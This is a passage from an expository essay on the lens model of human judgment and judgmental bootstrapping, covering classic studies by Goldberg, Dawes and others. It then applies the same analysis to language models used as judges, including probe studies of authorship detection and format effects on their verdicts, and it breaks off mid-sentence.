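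The raw gains in G R_s were 0.35 with task information, 0.25 with cognitive feedback, 0.17 with outcome feedback and 0.28 with no feedback. These gains are hard to compare because the groups started at different levels, and a group that starts low has more room to improve. After adjusting for starting level and task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about 0.1 to G R_s. They found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped.

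Learning the right answer doesn't help judges. At the average R_e of 0.79, the cues leave 38 per cent of the variance in the criterion unexplained, so even a judge with perfect weights would repeatedly learn that the verdict was off, and might respond by changing weights that were already right. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier experiments in which outcome feedback made learning worse. Task information avoids this problem because it is averaged over many cases before the judge sees it.

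### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Bootstrapping replaces the judge with a model of that judge, instead of trying to improve the judge through feedback. As early as 1923, Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using linear models to find out what was in a corn judge's mind. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a model could be more accurate than the expert.

Goldberg's motivating case was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a model to the outcomes. The psychologist also gets bored, tired and distracted, and so judges identical cases differently. Goldberg argued that a regression could separate this random error from the psychologist's policy without outcome data.

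To test whether it works, he needed a task with known outcomes. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, had collected the results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. Psychiatrists had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, or clearly neurotic, meaning disturbed but in touch with it. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A weighted sum seemed poorly suited to the task, because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores.

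The typical clinician had an achievement of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they were built from, and no clinician beat their model by a sizable margin. Goldberg's averages for the components explain why the models' gain was so small. The clinicians had a G of 0.68, an R_e of 0.46 and an R_s of 0.77, so departing from their own weights lowered their achievement by about 0.07. Their C was 0.08, so whatever they saw in a profile beyond a weighted sum raised it by about 0.05.

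Goldberg had first tested each model on the same verdicts he used to fit it, which can overstate a model's accuracy, so he repeated the comparison on new cases. When he fitted the models to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the average gain was still 0.03 and the models still outperformed the judges in 86 per cent of comparisons. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles, the gain was 0.02 and the models outperformed the judges in 72 per cent of comparisons.

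The gain shrank more in the hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate. It was 0.05 when Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the same 200 profiles, but 0.01 when he fitted them on 33 profiles, or three per cue. Published gains from studies with few cases per cue are therefore probably too high.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than modelling the clinicians. The mean rating of all 29 had an achievement of 0.35, higher than the typical model, while a model of that mean rating had only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising R_s to 0.89, and it kept what the clinicians jointly knew that a weighted sum could not capture. The drawback is that every clinician must read every profile. Goldberg suggested modelling the mean rating once and then using the model for later patients.

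He also looked for a way to identify the best clinician without knowing the diagnoses. Consistency did not help, because R_s was unrelated to accuracy among the 29 clinicians. Karelaia and Hogarth's correlation of 0.52 between R_s and achievement compares group averages across different tasks, so it does not justify trusting the most consistent of several judges on the same task.

### Random weights and equal weights

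Other researchers soon repeated the result. At the University of Illinois, Wiggins and Kohen asked 80 psychology students to predict the first-year marks of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. A linear model beat all 80 judges. In a repeat at the University of Oregon, models beat 40 of 41 judges.

In 1971, Dawes studied the admissions committee of the Oregon psychology department, which had admitted 111 graduate students between 1964 and 1967. In 1969, the department's staff rated how well each student had done. The committee's ratings at admission had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings. A model of the committee, which used a standard admissions test, undergraduate marks and the selectivity of the student's previous college, reached 0.25. The committee's figure is based on just 23 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

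Dawes had explained the models' advantage by saying that decision makers apply sound principles poorly and that a model extracts those principles. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to make 10,000 linear models with random weights for each task. The assistant put every cue on the same scale and set its direction to match how it should predict the criterion, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The size of each weight was random.

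Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published these results in 1974, and Dawes later set them out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, as shown in the table. An "improper" model uses weights that were not chosen to best fit the criterion. The last task in the table comes from a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, in which people learned to estimate a value that depended on the size, shape and greyness of an ellipse.

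| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model, new cases | Outcome model, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Marks, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Marks, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon admissions | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
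| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | — | 0.97 |

On average, the random models were more accurate than the judges in four of the five tasks and as accurate in the fifth. They were also about as accurate as the models of the judges, or more accurate, in every task except the ellipses. Models that gave each cue the same weight were more accurate than the models of the judges in all five tasks.

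The lens model equation lets us estimate knowledge from these figures. The accuracy of any weighted sum of the cues is its matching multiplied by R_e, so dividing its accuracy by the figure in the last column gives the matching. This is 0.72 for the models of the Illinois judges, 0.74 for random weights and 0.87 for equal weights. For Goldberg's clinicians, the corresponding values are 0.67, 0.65 and 0.74. Clinicians who had trained for years weighed the 11 scores about as well as random weights did once the direction of each score was set. The ellipse judges did better than random weights, with 0.92 against 0.87, on a task with no prior lore in which they learned the true value after every trial.

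Random weights do well because the accuracy of a weighted sum changes little as its weights move away from the best ones. Suppose one formula counts the first of two cues double and another counts the second double. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two formulas still correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.50, as admissions tests and marks might, the formulas correlate at 0.93. Equal weights have a further advantage because they are close to the average of all 10,000 random formulas, and averaging cancels many of the separate formulas' errors.

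In 2020 Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel studied three samples of candidates for executive jobs, 847 people in all, whom experienced assessors at a consulting firm had scored on seven dimensions. In two samples, all 10,000 random formulas predicted job performance better than the assessors' overall judgment did. In the third, 77 per cent of the formulas did.

The models still depend on human knowledge, because people chose the cues and set their directions. With random directions as well as random weights, the average accuracy would be zero. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, after which simple addition is enough. But the results undermine the belief that a model of the judge works by capturing the judge's detailed knowledge of how to weight the cues. In 1972 Dawes was still reluctant to give up that belief entirely.

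Camerer also compared bootstrapping with equal weights in his 1981 paper, which recommended bootstrapping even without a criterion. He did not specify the general conditions under which one would beat the other. Someone who knows the direction of every cue can use equal weights without collecting any verdicts. Modelling a judge is more useful when the directions are in doubt, but the model then copies any direction the judge has wrong.

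### How large the gain is

Across all of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, replacing judges with models of those judges produced an average gain of 0.09. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated G R_e from published components and did not test any model on new cases, so Goldberg's warning about small samples applies. The gain varied with what the judges knew beyond the measured cues.

| Environments | Unmodelled agreement (C) | Gain (G R_e − r_a) |
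|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Judges with some training | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Expert judges | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Cue values supplied | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cue values worked out by the judge | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The pattern follows from the formula for the gain, because a model discards both the judge's inconsistency and whatever the judge knows outside the weighted sum. For experts, the loss of that knowledge nearly cancels the benefit of consistency. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that laboratory studies often used tasks designed to leave no room for such knowledge (C), which helps the model.

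Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded every study in which judges got feedback or could learn during the task, because professionals seldom get regular feedback in practice. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The average gain from modelling a judge was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so these data don't establish that modelling an expert helps.

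Kaufmann and Wittmann found a positive gain in 42 of the 52 tasks, although several of those gains round to zero. Replacing students with their models would have raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.24 when the task was to estimate runners' marathon times from short profiles. Replacing four weather forecasters with their models would not have improved accuracy on any of four tasks. When clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot scores, their models were less accurate than they were, by 0.14 to 0.19. The equation implies that those judges' departures from their own weights were informative, but the estimates are uncertain because the study had 30 cases and ten cues.

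The two largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, come from a single 1978 study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale. Kaufmann and Wittmann weighted each task by its number of judges, so these two results have limited influence. Leaving both out would lower the overall gain to about 0.06 and the novices' gain to about 0.10.

Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) describes three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions, where money was at stake. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that, across the 11 tasks in his review, bootstrapping models were more accurate than people in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

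### The corrected figure of 0.23

Kaufmann and Wittmann also give a much larger estimate, a gain of 0.23 in 44 of the tasks, after a correction for flaws in how the studies measured judgment. Without the correction, the gain in those tasks was 0.07.

The method comes from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. In test theory, random error in two measures lowers the correlation between them. The method treats G as such a correlation and divides it by the square root of the product of the judge's and the criterion's reliabilities. It adjusts G further if the cases covered an unusually narrow or wide range. If both reliabilities are 0.80, an observed G of 0.68 becomes 0.85. With an R_e of 0.79, this raises the model's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.67. The method treats C as error and leaves it out.

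The result estimates what a model would achieve if the measurements contained no random error. No study observed a model beating its judge by an average of 0.23. A hospital that replaced its clinicians with models of them would have to fit the models to its existing verdicts and check them against its existing diagnoses, both of which contain random error, so the uncorrected figure better predicts what the hospital would see.

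The correction may also go too far. Random error in a judge's verdicts is unrelated to the cues, so with enough cases it does not change the relative weights in the regression. Dawes made the same point in 1972 about error in the criterion. Such error lowers R_s or R_e but barely affects G, which is a correlation between two sets of predictions that already exclude it. Some correction is fair when a study has few cases per cue, because random error then distorts the weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann, however, regard the corrected estimate as more accurate.

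The corrected analysis also shows a larger gain for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), the reverse of the main analysis. The correction can't be the cause, because the uncorrected figures for the same tasks also show a larger gain for experts (0.13) than for novices (0.02). A likelier cause is that this analysis averages each component over the tasks before combining them, while the main analysis calculates the gain for each task. The overall gain of 0.23 is higher than the gain for either group, so it can't be an average of the two. Kaufmann and Wittmann warn that the two analyses are not directly comparable and leave open whether experts or novices gain more.

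### Libby's loan officers

In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published study in which bootstrapping had failed. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios for each firm. On average the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly and their models 43.3. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77 per cent of the officers did better than their models. The officers were skilled and bankruptcy is a clear-cut criterion, so real expertise seemed to explain why they outperformed the models.

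Goldberg replied that the ratios were badly skewed. A few firms had extreme values, and a linear model's output changes in strict proportion to such values, while a sensible banker's judgement need not. He rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and refitted the models. This time 72 per cent of them did better than the officers they modelled.

Goldberg chose his rescaling after Libby had published, and a different choice might have given a different count. Libby's result also depended on a choice, to enter the ratios without rescaling them. A model of a judge includes the analyst's decisions about how to express each cue, and when judge and model are within two percentage points of each other, those decisions can determine which is more accurate.

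Both were less accurate than a much simpler rule based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities. That rule classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers beat it. The officers were given this ratio but put too much weight on the other information.

### Modelling the judge or modelling the outcome

A model of a judge can't correct the judge's weights, because that requires data on outcomes. Goldberg's clinicians had an achievement of 0.28, and an outcome model that used the same 11 scores reached 0.46. Modelling the clinicians closed about a sixth of that gap, and the rest came from the weights. Modelling improved even the weakest clinician's achievement, but only from 0.14 to 0.16.

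In the most extreme case, Einhorn's pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients survived. Some of the correlations had the wrong sign. Replacing them with models of their ratings changed accuracy by −0.01, because the pathologists had no valid policy for a model to apply more consistently. They went wrong in combining the features they had recorded from each slide, since those features did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a regression to the survival times.

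Writers often fail to separate the evidence for models of judges from the evidence for formulas fitted to outcomes. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas, and the formula was at least as accurate in every one. A later review of 136 studies of medical and psychological prediction found that formulas were usually at least as accurate as people, though people were sometimes more accurate. Kaufmann and Wittmann cite this literature as support for bootstrapping, but most of it compares people with formulas fitted to outcomes. Such formulas can improve on a judge's knowledge as well as consistency, so their success can't show how well a model of a judge will do.

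Dawes estimated that an outcome model needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. In the Oregon admissions study, weights fitted to half of the students scored 0.38 on the other half, while equal weights scored 0.48. Outcomes can also be missing for cases the judge turned down, as they were for the applicants the Oregon department rejected.

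### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for keeping a person in charge. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but a clinician knows that he broke his leg this morning. The clinician should overrule the formula. No analyst would have included broken legs as a cue, and past records would contain too few cases to estimate its weight.

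Knowledge of this kind enters the lens model equation through C. If it is decisive in only one case in several hundred, it barely changes the correlation across all cases, so a model can have the higher achievement and still make an absurd mistake that any person would have caught. Whether this matters depends on the mistake's consequences, which the correlation doesn't measure.

Most of the classic studies can't test the argument, because they gave judge and model the same information. Dawes acknowledged in 1972 that a clinician may notice things nobody has coded, such as a feeling of liking or disliking a patient, and that the comparisons omitted them. But in several of the studies Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had extra information and the formulas still did at least as well. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the gains from using a model are smaller when judges have their own sources of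 information, but they are not negative on average.

A clinician who has a fact that the formula lacks must also recognise whether it is decisive. Someone who overrules a formula for every interesting detail will bring back the inconsistency that the formula removed. People also notice a formula's blunders more readily than their own. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever beaten it.

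A modern test comes from the criminal courts. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant or hold them in jail until trial. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict which defendants would commit a pre-trial offence, mainly failing to appear in court. The judges had the charge and criminal record that the model used, and they also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers.

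Outcomes were known only for defendants whom judges had released, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on similar cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. They estimated that following the model's ranking could cut these offences by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more offences. That model was fitted to outcomes, but another model fitted to the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges. On balance, the extra information judges had from the courtroom had made their predictions worse.

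## Experiments that apply the equation to language models

Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer from the New York judges' decisions how the judges had used what they saw in court. With an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also record the internal states that lead to each verdict. Laubrock used this access when he computed the lens model equation for language models acting as judges, which let him distinguish a judge that fails to take in a valid cue from one that takes it in but uses it wrongly.

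### Encoding and readout

Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens into two stages. In the encoding stage, the language model turns the cues in a text into internal states, which are long lists of numbers. In the readout stage, it turns those states into an answer. Psychologists who study judgments of personality also distinguish detecting a cue from using it, but they can't look inside a human judge to see which step went wrong.

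To measure encoding, he trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states. If a probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the states contain the information. The model's own answers then show whether the readout uses it.

The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3) and their post-trained versions. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues.

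The main task was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock compared the probabilities the models gave to "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) as the next word, and averaged over both orders of the two options. This gives every text a graded score without the random sampling involved in having a model write out a reply.

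He reports accuracy as d′, a measure from signal detection theory that does not depend on where a judge sets its threshold. A judge with a d′ of 1 gives the AI text the higher "AI" score in 76 per cent of pairs of one AI text and one human text. The figure is 50 per cent, or chance, at a d′ of 0 and 24 per cent at −1.

The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the useful cues were ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. The average decline was similar with other wordings of the prompt, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

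The yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown most of this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts. A badly placed threshold can cause such uniform answers, but it can't push d′ below zero, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

### Negative matching

For the lens model analysis of the chat messages, Laubrock measured 34 cues, including length, readability, sentence structure, word frequency and features that students had named as signs of AI writing, such as dashes. R_e was 0.56, or 0.40 under cross-validation. The table gives the cross-validated G after post-training and the d′ of the answers before and after post-training. For Apertus and OLMo 2, "after" means after supervised fine-tuning.

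| Model | G after post-training | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.37 | −0.07 | +0.38 |

Ruth relies on length, which gives her little information about whether a proof is valid. Four of these five judges have a worse problem. Like the shopper who takes brown bananas for unripe ones, they treat some features as evidence for the wrong answer. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship. But in this collection, the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Gemma 3 12B's scores had almost no correlation with word length before post-training (−0.04)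 and a positive correlation after it (0.24).

Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing. Earlier AI assistants wrote formally, and many texts about AI describe them that way, but newer models wrote these messages under instructions to sound like a private group chat. His data can't test this explanation, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit it. The cues also overlap, so the regressions show which features were associated with the scores but not which ones caused them.

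When matching (G) is negative, the usual advice to make a judge more consistent would lower its achievement. Gemma 3 12B has a G of −0.58 and a cross-validated R_e of 0.40, so if C is 0, its achievement is −0.23 multiplied by R_s. Achievement would be −0.12 with an R_s of 0.50 and −0.21 with an R_s of 0.90. Judgmental bootstrapping, which raises R_s to 1, would lower it to −0.23.

Reversing every verdict would change d′ from −0.23 to +0.23 on these messages, but it would make the judge worse on other material. On the textbook summaries, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B judged fairly well, with a d′ of +0.68, and reversing its verdicts would lower that to −0.68.

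Laubrock also computed R_s, C and achievement, but the paper gives no values for them. The scores come from a fixed calculation, so asking the same question again would give essentially the same score. A low R_s would therefore not mean that the judge was erratic.

### Why the probes match so well

When Laubrock treated the probes as judges, their G was between 0.69 and 0.78 on the chats. The method almost guarantees a high value, so the contrast with −0.58 is less striking than it looks. A probe is trained on the correct answers, which makes it an outcome model. G measures how closely a linear prediction of those answers matches a linear prediction of the probe's scores, and the two will be similar whenever the probe is accurate.

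A probe's G shows that the internal states contain the cues in a usable form, but not how the model weighs them when it answers. Treating the two values as the skill of two rival judges would be a mistake, like fitting a formula to patients' diagnoses and then assuming that a clinician uses the formula's weights.

### Hotel reviews

Laubrock repeated the analysis on 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Guests wrote half of them, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel wrote the rest. People do little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. With 15 cues, R_e was 0.56, and cross-validation lowered it only to 0.55 because there were far more cases per cue than in the chats.

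Post-training lowered matching (G) from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. d′ changed in the same direction as G, falling from 0.45 to 0.08 in Gemma 3 4B and rising from 0.06 to 0.50 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models in the analysis treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this cue had almost no validity (0.03). They did not use first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (−0.33).

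Before post-training, Gemma 3 4B weighed the 15 cues about as well as the average human judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, but it was barely accurate. A rough explanation can be inferred from the published figures. If the scores in both groups of reviews are normally distributed with the same spread, a d′ of 0.45 in a balanced set corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 with the correct answers. If C is also 0, R_s is about 0.22 ÷ (0.83 × 0.56), or 0.47.

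The likely cause is that the base models judged positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones. Whether a review was positive explained 41 to 90 per cent of the variance in their scores, but it didn't help to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, because each group contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Laubrock had adjusted the 15 cues for whether a review was positive or negative, so a regression on them couldn't reproduce the models' preference for positive reviews.

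A linear model that predicts Gemma 3 4B's verdicts from the 15 cues would have an achievement of 0.83 × 0.56, or 0.46, about twice Gemma's own. Replacing the judge with this linear model, known as bootstrapping, would therefore have helped, at least in theory. But if the analyst had added a cue for whether the review was positive, the linear model would have copied Gemma's mistaken reliance on it and lost most of the gain. An analyst without the correct answers would have had no reason to leave that cue out.

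Post-training largely removed the preference for positive reviews in five of the six models. The average correlation between those five models' scores, calculated separately for positive and negative reviews, rose from 0.36 to 0.52. But Gemma 3 4B became less accurate and OLMo 2's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who took the growing agreement as a sign of greater knowledge would have been wrong about both.

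### What post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He did not compute the lens model equation for this task, so d′ is the only measure of accuracy. Its highest possible value was 4.54, which means that the judge ranked the true statement above the false one in all or nearly all pairs.

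Probes reached this maximum in all six base models, but some of the models' answers were poor. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belonged together, which makes a true denial look false. This may explain the earlier failure, but he did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this pattern.

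The training data may explain why post-training helped here but hurt judgments of authorship. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning conversations for OLMo 2 and a sample of those for Apertus. He found requests to judge whether statements were true in both, including 2,685 in the OLMo 2 data, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A search for set phrases can miss requests with unusual wording, and it can't show which conversations produced the improvement.

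### Teaching a judge with labelled texts

Correctly labelled examples in the prompt improved the authorship judgments somewhat. With 16 examples, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 remained below chance on the chats, with d′ of −0.27 and −0.17.

Laubrock then tested the effect of labels directly by fine-tuning copies of the OLMo 2 base model. Each copy learned from the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some also received 1,994 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. One group of these copies got correct labels, another got random labels, and a third got labels based on a stereotype, which marked the more formal texts as AI regardless of author. The table shows the d′ of the copies' answers after fine-tuning.

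| Test texts | No authorship examples | Correct labels | Random labels | Stereotype labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels turned a judge that was poor at identifying AI-written news into an excellent one. The judge also improved on newspaper segments by a different AI writer and on textbook summaries. On chat messages, however, the same training pushed its accuracy below chance, because the features that distinguish AI-written news don't distinguish AI-written chat messages in the same way.

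Laubrock checked this explanation message by message. He trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats, where it ranked human and AI messages in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the copies trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the copies trained on random labels. The copies trained on correct labels still encoded who had written each chat message about as well as before, but they applied weights they had learned from news, which were wrong for the chats.

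A judge's high score on held-out cases of the kind it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on new kinds of cases. Even success on the textbook summaries did not carry over to the chats. The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse, because the copies trained only on ordinary conversations did not show the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2.

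### Recognising a cue and being influenced by it

Probes require access to a model's internal states. *What Counts as Evidence?* needs only a model's answers, so it could include commercial models.

In one of its tests, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, separately, which version of the fact it supports. Then they swap the two records, changing nothing else. If the records alone determine the model's verdicts, the swap changes how often it supports a given version by 100 percentage points.

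The table gives this effect for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column, also in percentage points, shows how much the verdict depended on whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
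| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

A judge's ability to identify good evidence is thus a poor predictor of how it will decide. All six models identified the better record almost every time, but its influence on their verdicts ranged from none to total. The record may carry some weight even when its measured effect is zero, because a stronger influence could be settling every case. In Qwen3.5-27B, another model with nearly perfect recognition, changing the order of the reports moved choices by 43.7 points towards whichever report came last.

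The researchers could change how two larger Qwen models used the evidence. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing them raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 0.6 points. Even adding irrelevant text reduced the influence of report order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

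The weighting rule resembles the task information that helped human judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, but there the correct weights came from a known criterion. The benchmark can't be used to calculate G, or to show that responding more to the record made the verdicts more accurate, because its disputed facts have no correct answer. When also given a trusted report that settled the fact, all three Qwen models were right every time, with or without the rule.

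### One evaluation, two output formats

An LLM judge may also give conflicting verdicts because of the format it has to answer in. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

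Feldhus and colleagues looked for the source of such conflicts by tracing which connections inside five open-weight models affected the models' verdicts. The tasks covered grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, customer reviews and preferences between chatbot answers. They did this once for ratings from 1 to 5 and once for labels such as yes and no. They call the connections shared by both formats the Latent Evaluator, and those used for only one format the Task Formatters. Switching off the Latent Evaluator made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, it usually lowered scores on tests of general knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components did.

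They then recorded the evaluator's activity during a five-star rating and inserted it into the same model during a yes-or-no question that it would normally answer "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed at least 99 per cent of verdicts on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed 97 per cent on sentence similarity and no more than about 5 per cent on any other task. More than half of the verdicts changed in only seven of the 24 combinations of model and task with results.

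Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatting stage, which may not work with a pattern of activity from another format. They acknowledge that the evaluation itself might differ between formats in those cases, but note that a smaller, more targeted change did affect the output in other tests. The evidence that both formats rely on one stable evaluation is strong for Qwen2.5-7B and weaker for the other models.

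If they are right, an analyst could fit two different sets of weights to one model, depending on the format, and each could have a high R_s. A poor G in one format might then be partly due to the format. Developers can sometimes work around this problem. On a small set of preference data, a score read directly from the evaluator was more accurate than the model's top-ranked rating in four of the five models. On customer reviews, an average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities worked even better.

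Formatting is an unlikely explanation for Laubrock's negative values. He built hybrids that took their lower layers from one version of a model and their upper layers from another. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, Apertus had a d′ of 0.59 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.04 for the fine-tuned model and 0.43 for the base model. Changes in the early layers were therefore enough to spoil the judgment, before the stage that selects an output word. Some hybrids did better or worse than both of the models they came from, so this method identifies influential layers but doesn't prove that the faulty calculation happens there.

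### Larger judges

Negative matching may mainly affect small models. In pilot work, Laubrock had four commercial models judge the same kind of German chat messages. These included AI messages that two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written. None of the four models labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI, whichever of five prompts was used. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7 per cent of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 per cent.

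Their confidence ratings were more accurate than their labels. Depending on the prompt, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 0.53 and 0.73 for GPT-5.4. Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, was below chance, at 0.20 to 0.34. The larger models mostly ranked the messages correctly but set the threshold for "AI" far too high. A developer with some labelled messages could correct that by moving the threshold, but this would not help a judge with negative matching.

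In the main experiments, the models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Developers often let an LLM judge reason before it gives a verdict, which might change the cues it uses. Grading helpfulness or checking a proof may also depend on cues that have little in common with those for judging authorship.

Researchers can apply the lens model equation to a commercial model without the access to internal states that training probes requires, because the equation needs only cues, verdicts and a criterion. *What Counts as Evidence?* includes GPT-6 Sol but lacks a criterion for the disputed cases, and Weller and Barkett compare cue weights estimated from archived decisions without computing the full equation. Values of G and R_s for the strongest LLM judges are therefore still missing.

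## Regression studies of AI verdicts on real cases

Courts, banks and schools keep files with the facts of past cases and either a decision or a later outcome. An analyst can show the facts to a language model, collect its verdicts, and regress both the verdicts and the recorded decisions or outcomes on the same cues. Most studies that use this form of policy capturing don't compute the lens model equation, but several report statistics close to its components.

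### Similar weights and similar predictions

Weller and Barkett estimate weights by logistic regression and compare an institution's with a language model's by cosine similarity. If the institution's weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the model's are b₁, b₂ and so on:

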